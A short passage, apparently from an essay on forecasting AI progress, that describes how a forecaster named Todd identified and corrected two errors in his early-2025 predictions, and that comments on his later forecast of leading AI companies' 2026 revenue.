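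Todd's account of his own errors comes closest to showing an individual forecaster learning. He says he made two mistakes in early 2025. He expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to fall partway back to the older trend, and he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, when on a steady exponential trend it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes around the end of 2025. His later forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' 2026 revenue may prove too high, as should sometimes happen to someone who has stopped underestimating progress.
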